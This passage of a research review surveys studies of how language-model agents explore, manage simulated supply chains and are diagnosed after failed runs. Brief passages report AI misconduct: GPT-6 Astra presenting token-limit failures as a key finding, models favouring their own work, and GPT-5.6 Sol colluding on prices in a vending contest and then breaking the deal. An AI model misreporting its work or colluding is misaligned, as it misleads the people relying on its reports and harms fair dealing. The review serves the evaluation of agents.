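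The paper doesn't explain these swings. They may come partly from a model's habits about where to search. Each narrow peak lies 0.05 from a point that a player reaches by repeatedly halving the interval (1.25 and 6.25), where the curve is already at almost 80% of its maximum. A player who tries whole numbers sees almost no sign of either peak.

GPT-5's tree result is more reliable, because it also scored below the baseline on two further trees (0.67 against 0.93, and 0.61 against 0.89). On the clauses, GPT-5 was roughly level with the baseline at 36 queries, averaging 0.73 over four sets of clauses against the baseline's 0.75. It scored higher than the baseline on one of those sets, 0.83 to 0.74. At 48 queries, the baseline scored higher on all four.

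JafariRaviz and colleagues also generated 50 new versions of each game. With 48 queries, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.23 on the curves, 0.66 on the trees and 0.42 on the clauses, compared with 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the baselines. The small model's weakness is therefore not limited to the three original examples. But this check tested only Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do on 50 curves.

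### Splitting the budget as a test

The group then divided the same number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. For instance, they replaced one run of 48 queries with two runs of 24. No run had access to the others' results.

An ideal player gains nothing from using several short runs instead of one long run, because the long run could make all the same queries and find the same best value. This holds on the tree too, where every queried node must connect to the root. Each short run explores a connected piece that includes the root, so the pieces together are also connected and one run could legally explore them all.

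If splitting raises a model's score, the model's long runs must have been worse than they could have been. One could object to the baselines because the people who designed them knew where the traps were. That objection doesn't apply to splitting, which uses only the model's own play.

Splitting one run of 48 queries into four runs of 12 raised the average score across the ten model versions from 0.48 to 0.67 in the curve game, from 0.68 to 0.90 in the tree game and from 0.58 to 0.68 in the clause game. GPT-5 gained a lot in the tree game but practically nothing in the other two.

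The tree scores suggest why it works. The first row below is calculated for the thoughtless player, who picks a random branch in each run and follows it down. The other rows are the models' results.

| Player | 1 run of 48 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random branch, followed down | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
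| Qwen3-4B | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Qwen2.5-7B matches the thoughtless player almost exactly, and GPT-5 is close. Splitting helps such a player only because each new run is another chance to pick a good branch first. The baseline program also plays this way if it always continues from the highest value found, and the group reports that this version does about as well as Qwen2.5-7B.

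Qwen3-4B was the only model that did well on the tree in a single run, and splitting didn't help it. (The paper says that splitting improved every model in every game, but its numbers include several exceptions.) This fits a second proof in the study, which shows that splitting raises the chance of success when that chance is low and grows more slowly than the number of queries. Suppose the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of queries. If a run of 48 succeeds 20% of the time, a run of 24 succeeds 14% of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds 26% of the time. If the long run succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two short runs succeeds is only 87%.

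Runs can also be too short. Splitting 36 queries among four runs gives each run nine, and nine steps down a good branch reach only 33 of the 45 points, a score of 0.73. GPT-5 scored 0.93 with three runs and 0.65 with four.

A gain on this test shows that long runs were poor, but they can also be poor without a gain, as GPT-5's clause results illustrate. A gain also doesn't identify the fault, because a fresh start gives the model both a new first choice and a shorter history to read, and either could help.

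### Replacing the history with a summary

To test whether the long history was misleading the model, the group replaced it with a summary at regular intervals. They tried this only with Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries and the best number of summaries for each game, its scores rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on the main curve, from 0.71 to 0.82 on the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the clauses. On the 50 new versions of each game, four summaries helped about as much as splitting into four runs, but both left the model at roughly half the baseline's score on the curves.

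The summaries do more than shorten the history, although they contain no new facts about the game. Each one describes the model as a new agent replacing one that was "terminated". On the curve, the summary lists the gaps between queried points and includes the question of whether the previous agent got stuck near a local maximum. On the tree, it includes advice not to "blindly continue the last path". A model might do better with this advice even if it kept its full history in view, but the group didn't test that.

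The tree summary also changes which options are listed for the model. In ordinary play, the reply to each query lists only the nodes that have just become available, with a reminder that older ones remain open. Inside a chain, the only new node is the next one down, so going deeper is the easiest way to continue, whatever the values are. The summary instead lists every available node, grouped by distance from the root. Karim and Keon's protein search improved in much the same way when the prompt listed untried variants, so some of the early commitment on the tree may come from how the software presents the options.

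### How much the designers knew

The baselines' settings were not finely tuned. On the main curve with 48 queries, the program beat every model when it used between half and all of its queries to spread out. On the clauses, using at least 30% random settings was enough. But the people who chose to have the program spread out knew about the narrow peak. Using 80% of the queries that way would be wasteful on a curve with one broad hill, and a model has to decide without knowing which sort of curve it faces. The curve prompt at least includes a warning that there may be many local maximums, while the tree prompt doesn't mention traps.

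The direct evidence of early commitment comes from runs of Qwen2.5-7B. In the curve runs the study prints, it spread out its first six queries and then made the other 42 close to hills it had found. On the tree, it almost always moved to a neighbour of its last node until the branch ended. On the clauses, it changed very few variables at a time, and in some runs it found a high score and then submitted the same setting repeatedly. The study prints no such records for GPT-5. GPT-5's tree scores fit early commitment, but its curve and clause scores could also come from other kinds of poor search.

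### Novelty and future possibilities in Little Alchemy 2

In the trap games, a node number or a point on a curve gives no clue about what lies beyond it. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses a game whose options do give such clues. In Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations of the game's 720 elements work, so random attempts rarely succeed.

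In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B discovered 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25, and GPT-4o discovered 35. Human players averaged 42. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

A player may try an element because it is new or because it could lead to many others. To separate these motives, Pan and colleagues gave every element two values. Its uncertainty depends on how often the player has used it:

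uncertainty = √(log T / (n + 1))

Here T is the number of attempts and n is how many of them used this element. After 100 attempts, an unused element has an uncertainty of 2.15, and one used nine times has 0.68. This uncertainty term is close to the bonus in UCB.

The other value is called empowerment, and it estimates how much an element opens up. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. For a combination of two elements, the formula is

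empowerment = P(the combination works) × Σ P(it makes element i) × empowerment of i

The estimates come from a neural network in earlier work on human players, and they rise slightly when an attempt succeeds and fall slightly when one fails. A regression uses both values to predict whether the player chose each element. If a player has often used "human" and never used "alien", choosing "alien" counts towards uncertainty and choosing "human" counts towards empowerment.

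Human choices followed both values. The models gave empowerment almost no weight, except for o1, which gave it more weight than humans did. Raising the temperature made the other models favour unused elements more and repeat fewer combinations, but it didn't make them choose more promising ones, and most of the new combinations failed.

To find out why the other models ignored empowerment, the group examined Llama 3.1 70B with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features, some of which may correspond to recognisable quantities. The feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 of 80 (a correlation of 0.73), and the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted the choice was in layer 1. The group concludes that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment, which is what the group means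 by thinking too fast in its title.

The paper's own intervention makes it hard to accept that the model's choice is final in layer 1. Switching off the empowerment feature in layer 72 made the model rely on empowerment even less, so activity in that layer still affected the choice. An early feature may predict choices simply because it identifies elements that the model tends to pick. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's answers invalid, so that feature probably does more than track uncertainty. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that Llama represents empowerment late and gives it little influence.

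"Early" also means different things for the two models. Qwen2.5-7B commits early in a series of queries, while Llama supposedly commits early within the computation of a single answer. Splitting the budget gives a model more first choices but no more computation for each, whereas written reasoning adds computation. Pan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's reasoning as quick and thin, and report that DeepSeek's reasoning model repeatedly went over combinations and past attempts.

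This may be why reasoning appears so useful in Little Alchemy 2 and so unhelpful in the trap games. A model can get useful ideas by thinking about what the "human" element could combine with, but it can't learn about an unseen stretch of curve that way. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning, and it may have remembered some Little Alchemy 2 recipes, which are easy to find online.

### First attempts in research work

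Evidence on current models comes from a much less controlled setting. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None of the models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable averaged 82% on these tasks and Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

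The percentages are shares of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. They cover several kinds of work, including graphic design, so they don't show how much of a model's shortfall comes from keeping its first attempt. A model can also keep its first attempt because it doesn't detect the problem, which is a different fault from detecting the problem and not looking for an alternative.

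*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the previous round that looks more like a failure to see the problem. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities instead of fixing the limit and rerunning the experiment.

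Splitting the budget among several independent runs would be harder to apply here than in the trap games. The runs might make the same mistake about the token limit, and someone has to pick the best one. Software could do that on the curve by comparing numbers, but a research report has no such number. The models may not be reliable judges either, since those in Hong's tests preferred their own output to better human work.

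## A supply-chain simulation that separates noticing from acting

When a model kept a flawed first attempt in Epoch AI's research tasks, it was hard to tell whether it had missed the problem or had seen it and carried on. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026) separates the two with a supply-chain simulation in which the agent must write down each week what it thinks is going wrong. The paper compares the agent's costs with those of a decision rule that sees the same weekly reports. Four recent models noticed most disruptions almost immediately, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignores every warning sign.

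### Twenty-six orders and six hidden conditions

The agent runs the import desk of an electronics company for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost down. It starts with 80 units in stock, and customers want about 20 a week. Each week it orders up to 100 units and picks a supplier and a route. The Suez Canal route costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while the route around the Cape costs $6 and takes four. Every unit in stock or at sea costs $1 a week, and every missed sale costs $20.

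The agent can also fly in up to 20 units a week at $15 each, and they arrive the following week. It can fix the current freight rate for several weeks, inspect a delivery for defects, or pay for a report on the canal or the cheapest supplier.

Six conditions change in the background, and the agent normally sees only signs of them.

| Condition | Possible disruption | Weekly sign | Why the sign can mislead |
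|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Promotion, seasonal rise or lasting decline | Units sold and a forecast | A promotion and a seasonal rise look alike in the first week |
| Cheapest supplier | Ships nothing, or closes for good | On-time score | The score is one level better than the truth |
| Freight market | Rates rise to four times normal | Rate index | Random noise |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold | Days that ships wait to unload | The two look alike in the first week |
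| Quality | 6% of units are defective | Inspection result | Random noise |
| Canal | Closure | Number of ships passing through | A false alarm looks like the first week of a closure |

Software draws all the disruptions and signs before a run starts, and the agent's orders can't change them. Every model and comparison rule therefore faces the same 26 weeks. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 scenarios from a pool of 200, leaving out those in which reading the signs made little difference to the cost. Of the 50, 12 have short, separate disruptions, 15 combine long port congestion with rising demand, and 23 have three or more disruptions at once.

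An order goes through only if the agent includes a written rationale. GPT-5 mini later reads each rationale, without seeing the true conditions, and lists the conditions that the text presents as current problems.

### From noisy signs to probabilities

This kind of task is a partially observable decision process, which means the agent can't see the true state. In each round the agent acts and receives a reward or penalty, the state may change, and the agent gets an observation that is only a clue to the new state. In a simple bandit, the average reward of each arm is also hidden, but it stays fixed.

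A good decision in such a process depends on how likely each possible state is. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a standard example with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. Each sound points to the correct door 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second sound also comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 97% and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. The tiger is probably behind the left door in both cases, but opening the right door is worthwhile only after the second sound.

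A Bayes filter keeps these probabilities up to date in two steps. It first predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Suppose the canal in *STOCKTAKE* was in its early-warning state last week. From there, it has a 50% chance of closing this week and a 20% chance of producing a false alarm. Then the number of ships collapses, which happens in either of these cases but not otherwise. The probability of a real closure is now

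0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71

If the number is still low a week later, the closure is certain, because a false alarm lasts only one week.

### Fair and privileged reference policies

A privileged reference policy has information that the agent lacks. If it had access to the canal's true state, it would never pay for a detour because of a false alarm. An agent that took a sensible precaution at 71% would look worse, even though it couldn't have known the alarm was false. The cost difference would then reflect both the agent's missing information and its poor decisions.

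This problem affects the main comparison in *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a supermarket simulation. The agents started with 30,000 in cash and had up to 180 days. The net worth of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell to 24,351, while the reference policy ended with 131,510. But the reference policy had direct access to each supplier's quality and the effects of news events, whereas the agents had to infer quality from return rates and reviews.

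Zhang and colleagues also measured what the agents did before and after each decision, which narrows down the causes. Across all model runs, agents chose the best-quality supplier 21.5% of the time, about as often as a random pick among five would, and the cheapest 55.6% of the time. They may not have worked out which suppliers were good, or they may have known and bought cheaply anyway. The evidence on prices is clearer, because the agents could estimate a good price from their sales records. Even the closest model's prices were off by an average of 18%.

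Other business simulations have no reference policy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500, and compared them with one person's five-hour attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. The totals showed that the agents were unreliable, but not why.

In the records, agents often assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its expected delivery date, got an error when they tried to stock the machine, and then reacted to a crisis that didn't exist. Backlund and Petersson also tested whether a full memory caused the failures, but found almost no relationship between when a model's memory filled up and when its sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17). This is good evidence that misreading the situation started many failures, but it doesn't show how much money the misreading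 cost.

Higher balances also don't show how agents behaved. In a later contest between vending agents, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, which the balances don't reveal.

Deb and Krishnan avoid the privileged comparison by giving their reference policy the same weekly reports the agent receives. The policy runs one Bayes filter for each of the six conditions and uses the probabilities to simulate about 200 possible futures. It then tries a short list of actions in those futures and picks the cheapest. The reference is fair in the sense that it has no access to the hidden state.

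### The skill score and the results

The other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores the warning signs. It orders enough each week to bring the total in stock and on order up to a fixed target, which covers four weeks of average demand plus a safety margin:

target = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

The skill score places the agent between this rule and the reference policy:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

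In one scenario, the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference policy averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude's skill score was (9101 − 8539) / (9101 − 6932) = 0.26, meaning it saved about a quarter as much as the reference policy did. A score below 0 means the agent spent more than the simple rule. Scores above 1 are possible because the reference policy does not find the cheapest decisions in every scenario.

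The table shows the results. The delay, or detection lag, is the average number of weeks between the start of a disruption and its first mention in a rationale, counting only the disruptions that the model noticed.

| Model | Disruptions noticed | Delay in weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
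| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed disruptions about equally well, so differences in noticing can't easily explain such large differences in skill. The two models with negative mean scores were slightly faster to notice them. One of these, DeepSeek, beat the simple rule in more than half of the scenarios, but its mean is negative because its bad runs were very expensive.

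### A run that froze and a run that overspent

The example with a skill of 0.26 comes from a scenario where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24. Sonnet recognised the problem in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order to see whether conditions would ease. Some of its later orders got stuck at the port. In week 22, when its shelves were empty, it counted 104 units in transit as "roughly 4–5 weeks of cover" and ordered nothing more by sea through week 24. Weeks 21 to 24 cost between $660 and $823 each.

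Deb and Krishnan describe this as freezing, but the more important error was probably to treat congestion as a reason to wait, when goods take at least three weeks to arrive. The final stop in ordering probably mattered less, because a sea order placed in week 22 would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, too late for the empty shelves. The trapped orders landed together that week, when only about 60 units of demand remained. A suitable fix would be for the harness to project the stock on the shelf for each coming week, allowing for port delays, so that Sonnet is less likely to treat trapped units as available.

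DeepSeek made the opposite mistake in a scenario where the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. It detected both the closure and the reopening. In between, it fixed the freight rate for four weeks, flew in units and placed orders for 80 more on top of 117 already in transit. The 197 units were nearly ten weeks of normal demand, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45. Customs also held up the port in weeks 6 and 7, so the response to the closure was not the only cause of the high costs in those weeks.

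For this run, a better fix would be to compare the cost of each precaution with the loss it is likely to prevent. Flying in a unit costs $15. It saves $20 if it prevents a missed sale, and otherwise it replaces a later sea order worth about $4. Air freight therefore pays only if the agent is at least 69% sure it would otherwise miss the sale. Telling the agent to respond more strongly to the problems it notices might have helped Sonnet's run but would have made DeepSeek's worse.

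The two models did not always behave this way. Sonnet spent more than the simple rule in nine of the 49 scenarios with a usable skill score, and in all nine its air freight spending was larger than the entire excess. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so Sonnet could evidently notice a real problem and still pay too much to deal with it.

Deb and Krishnan see the reverse in GPT-5.4, which ordered no inspections in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems. Skipping them may not be a mistake. A delivery of 20 units with 6% defects contains 1.2 defective units on average, and an inspection recovers 70% of them. Each recovered unit saves at most $35 ($15 of rework and a $20 missed sale), so an inspection costs $40 and saves at most about $29. Inspecting would save money only on larger deliveries.

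### How much of the gap comes from acting?

Earlier work on the knowing-doing gap used bandit choices and probes of a model's internal activity. This study also measures what the choices cost, but its measure of knowing is coarse: a disruption counts as noticed when the model names it in its rationale. A model that named all six conditions every week would be credited with noticing every disruption immediately. The study doesn't report how often the models raised false alarms. Sonnet's air orders mostly coincided with real disruptions, but the study gives no similar count for DeepSeek or Grok. Frequent false alarms could explain both DeepSeek's and Grok's fast detection and their high costs, in which case the models would be misreading the signs.

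Naming a condition also doesn't show that the model has a good estimate of how severe it is or how long it will last. Someone who knows the port is congested may still be wrong about when the next ship will unload.

Another measure, the knowing-doing rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed disrupted weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock. In the scenarios with long port congestion, it was between 34% and 43% for every model. This may not be direct evidence of a failure to act, because Deb and Krishnan found that stockouts were less frequent in disrupted weeks that the models had not diagnosed. Sonnet ran out in 34% of diagnosed weeks and 19% of undiagnosed ones. The other three models ran out in 24% to 26% of diagnosed weeks and 11% to 14% of undiagnosed ones.

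Diagnoses and stockouts probably occur together because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to handle, which the study calls a severity confound. Diagnosing a problem is unlikely to cause a stockout. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks before the diagnosis. The measure would be more useful alongside the reference policy's stockout rate for the same weeks, which would give some idea of how many stockouts an agent could have avoided.

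The reference policy also has an advantage because its filters use the true probabilities, such as the 50% and 20% in the canal example, while the prompt states only that a false alarm and a real closure look the same at first. An agent may therefore score below 1 partly because the prompt omits these numbers. The comparison with the simple rule doesn't have this problem, because that rule uses only average demand, its usual variation and the costs. The negative scores are therefore stronger evidence of bad decisions than Sonnet and GPT-5.4 scoring below 1, although false alarms could still explain some of the negative scores.

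One way to test the effect of missing probabilities is to put the filter's results in the prompt, as Chattopadhayay and Halder did with GPT-4o in the tiger game. Without help, the model opened a door after the first sound in every episode and chose correctly in 32 of 40. Asking it to describe its beliefs in words changed nothing. When software supplied the exact probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40. In a separate set of episodes with the same help, it chose correctly in only 21 of 25, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the extra listening suggests that some apparent failures to act come from lacking a usable probability.

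Each model also ran only once per scenario. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports on games in which four agents managed successive links of a supply chain. With earlier models, total costs in identical games varied by 13% to 46% of the mean. A 13% change in Sonnet's $8,539 would move its skill in that scenario by about 0.5. If that scenario is typical, averaging over 49 scenarios reduces the noise to about 0.07. That is small compared with the gap between the top two models and the bottom two, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet could be due to chance.

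Reruns can vary even more. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) repeated games with GPT-6 Luna using the same customer demand and settings. In one game, the measure of how strongly the last company in the chain amplified swings in demand rose from 8 to 134 on the rerun. Chains of agents magnify small differences, so *STOCKTAKE*, which has a single agent, should be steadier, but the same models might still act differently from its two example runs on a second attempt.

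### Separating the forecast from the order

Deb and Krishnan didn't test any repairs. If models notice changes well but order badly, one repair is to have the model describe the situation and a fixed rule place the order. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simpler task with one product. They scored profit as a share of what an agent would earn by meeting all demand without ever having leftover stock. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

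| Who decides | Fixed delivery times, artificial demand | Some orders never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule alone | 0.677 | 0.154 |
| Gemini alone | 0.630 | 0.353 |
| Gemini forecasts, rule orders | 0.709 | 0.218 |

With fixed delivery times, the combination did better than either part alone, as expected from the diagnosis. Gemini also adjusted poorly to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when leftover stock was expensive and 76% when it was cheap, while the rule had stock left over in 47% and 60%. This fits the overspending runs in *STOCKTAKE*, where the models seemed to give too little weight to the price of protection.

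But when demand was stable, Gemini's forecasts lowered the rule's score from 0.802 to 0.780. Baek and colleagues found that the model sometimes treated noise as a shift in demand, so the same agent can be poor at both noticing changes and acting on them.

A spending limit is a simpler fix for overspending. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget, which prevented extreme orders during shortages. Reinforcement learning also made such orders rarer. A budget would probably not help an agent that freezes, because it only stops the agent from buying too much.

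The fixed rule might not help with freezing either. It subtracts everything in transit from its target before ordering, and it cannot detect lost shipments. When a quarter of all orders never arrived, it kept counting the missing goods as stock on the way, much as Sonnet counted the units stuck at the port. Gemini did better on its own because it could infer that an order was missing and replace it.

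## Sorting failed agent runs and testing whether the fault recurs

In *STOCKTAKE*, the experimenters knew when each disruption began, so they could check whether an agent had noticed it. Developers whose coding or office agent fails rarely have that information. They must work out what went wrong from a log of messages, tool calls and results, sometimes more than 100 steps long. Most diagnostic methods explain one failed run at a time. *ProbeAgent* also tests whether the agent makes the same mistake on new tasks. For about half of the explanations that were fully tested, the mistake never recurred.

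### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several agents with different roles share a task. Expert annotators read 150 logs and built categories from the errors they found, instead of starting with a fixed list. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the finished work.

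Annotators also labelled the same logs independently to test whether the definitions were clear. The group measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a κ of 0.88. Two annotators would get this score if they agreed on 94% of labels and would have agreed on half by chance, since (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88. That is high, although the annotators had refined the definitions together over several rounds. People can apply the labels consistently, but one label can still cover several causes. For example, step repetition is a MAST mode, and Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated tool calls both when the record of the first call was missing and when it was fully visible.

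Cemri and colleagues tried repairs on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. On a set of small programming projects, clearer role instructions raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new workflow, which sent work back for revision until a senior agent approved it, raised the rate to 40.6%. These percentages are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 projects, so some of the gain may be luck. On an easier set of coding exercises, where ChatDev already solved 89.6%, the new workflow added only two percentage points. The repairs probably helped, but most of the projects still failed, and the success rates don't show whether the targeted errors became rarer.

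### Which step went wrong?

A category such as step repetition describes a whole run, but developers fixing a system usually also want to know which agent made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each label gives the responsible agent and the step of its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

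Three experts made these judgements by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the group discussed them. The benchmark's answers are therefore careful opinions about what would have happened with the error corrected, not results from rerunning the systems.

GPT-4o then searched for the labelled errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly picked the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage it got right, averaged over tests where it was given the correct answer to the original task and tests where it wasn't. Logs from the generated teams have at most ten steps, while those from the hand-built team, Magentic-One, have up to 130.

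| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, generated teams | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log identified the right agent about half the time, but found the right step no more often than guessing. The best method for finding the step averaged 14.2% over all the tests, while random guessing would average 11.6%. The best single result on the hand-built team was 8.8%, or five of 57 logs.

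Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful for collections of logs than for single runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. Developers could use that result to decide which component to work on first, even though the methods are unreliable on any one run. The test is fairly easy, however, because a method that always picked the web-browsing agent would also pass.

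Later methods do better. In July 2026, *AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, reported identifying both the right agent and the exact step in 28.8% of Who&When's cases. More than two thirds of the diagnoses were still wrong about the agent, the step or both.

### Checking a log against rules

A language model reading a long log must notice unaided when a statement at one step contradicts a tool's reply at another. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a list of such contradictions to start from. To build the list, a language model first writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. Each check specifies when it applies and what must then be true.

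In one example, a shop's agent looks up a product and tells the customer that there are 11 T-shirt options. One of the checks counts the options in the tool's reply and records that the agent's number is wrong. In another call, a language model then reads the log and all the recorded violations, picks the step where the run failed, and assigns the failure to one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or making up information.

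The group tested the method on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of these runs, with a kappa of 0.89. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the full method found the exact step, compared with GPT-5 reading the same logs without the extra evidence.

| Source of failed runs | Runs | GPT-5 alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
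| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Cloud incident handling | 42 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Mixed tasks from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over a modified version of Who&When's method. The average improvement over GPT-5 alone in the table is 19%. Even this figure is somewhat inflated, because the last column uses the best of several versions for each row, chosen on the same few dozen runs used to score it. On the cloud incidents, the best version used only a checklist of questions about the categories and no recorded violations. Those runs also have a median length of three steps, which makes the right step much easier to pick.

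The checks help least with some common failures. In a third of the retail runs, the annotators judged that the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. AgentRx never assigned this category, with or without the violations. A developer who relied on it would look for a fault in the agent's reading or planning in runs where the customer's request was incomplete.

A check can also detect a consequence of the mistake. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based the rest of its plan on it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. AgentRx diagnosed a blocked run, and someone acting on that diagnosis might have loosened the filter.

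Two careful groups can blame different steps of the same failed run because they define the decisive error differently. AgentRx looks for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one log from Who&When, the agents got past the labelled error by passing the job from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, after an error about a file that one agent had made up. The earlier error can still be decisive under Who&When's definition, because that definition allows the later actions to change as well.

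### Feeding the diagnosis back to the agent

*AgentDebug* tests whether diagnosing errors leads to better runs, which the main experiments on AgentRx don't. It sorts errors by the part of the agent that produced them, such as memory, planning or action, and looks for the earliest one that caused the rest. The agent then gets feedback about that error and tries the task again. Across household, web-shopping and general assistant tasks, this raised task success by up to 26% relative to other methods, equivalent to solving 63 tasks in 100 instead of 50.

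The newer AgentDebugX repaired 13 of 73 failed tasks in a single rerun, while competing methods repaired four to six. Successful repairs are better evidence for a diagnosis than a convincing explanation is, since a wrong diagnosis should help less. But a rerun can also succeed by luck. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* points out that the same input can lead an agent to different outputs, which makes failures hard to reproduce. Feedback may also work by giving the agent useful facts about that task. A repair that succeeds for either reason doesn't show that the agent would avoid the error on another task.

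A lesson from one failure can do harm elsewhere. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons kept in an agent's prompt misfired when the failure they described was absent, and that removing them improved performance. The paper's own system keeps lessons outside the prompt, retrieves them only when it detects a matching failure, and stores a new one only if the agent recovered. A fault that occurred once in unusual circumstances may not justify a permanent instruction, so it matters whether the fault is likely to recur.

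### Why one explained failure is weak evidence

An explanation for a failed run is nearly always available, whether or not it is right. Anyone who reads the log knows how the run ended and can usually find a step that seems to lead there. When Barke and colleagues ran their method on all 1,022 logs in a MAST collection, it produced a step, a category and supporting evidence for every one.

One way to test an explanation for a failure is to change the run. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a method called DoVer, which alters an intermediate state of the failed run and checks whether the failure disappears. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also replays runs with a change to measure the quality of diagnoses. In *Aegis*, models failed at an operation in the middle of a task but then performed it correctly in isolation, which changed the diagnosis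 from a lack of ability to distraction by the surrounding context.

Such tests can show that a step caused this particular failure, but not how the agent tends to behave. Suppose an agent fails to save a report once in 200 runs. Adding the missing save would repair that run, and DoVer would confirm the diagnosis, but the developer would learn little about the agent's next 199 runs.

### Following one missing file

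*ProbeAgent*, published in November 2026, looks for this tendency by giving the same agent new tasks. Its main example is the undelivered report described earlier, in which the agent computes the right total from a data file but never saves the result.

The process starts with a benchmark task that the agent has failed once. A language model builds a new version of the task with a different setting but the same question and required result. Each version comes with a program that checks the outcome and a reference solution. The software runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail. Another session of the language model then reads the instructions and the checking program, looking for missing requirements, leaked answers and ways to pass without doing the work.

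If the agent fails a test that has survived these checks, a language model explains the failure in four parts. For the missing report, they are:

- the error, which is leaving out the save
- the point where it happens, after the computation
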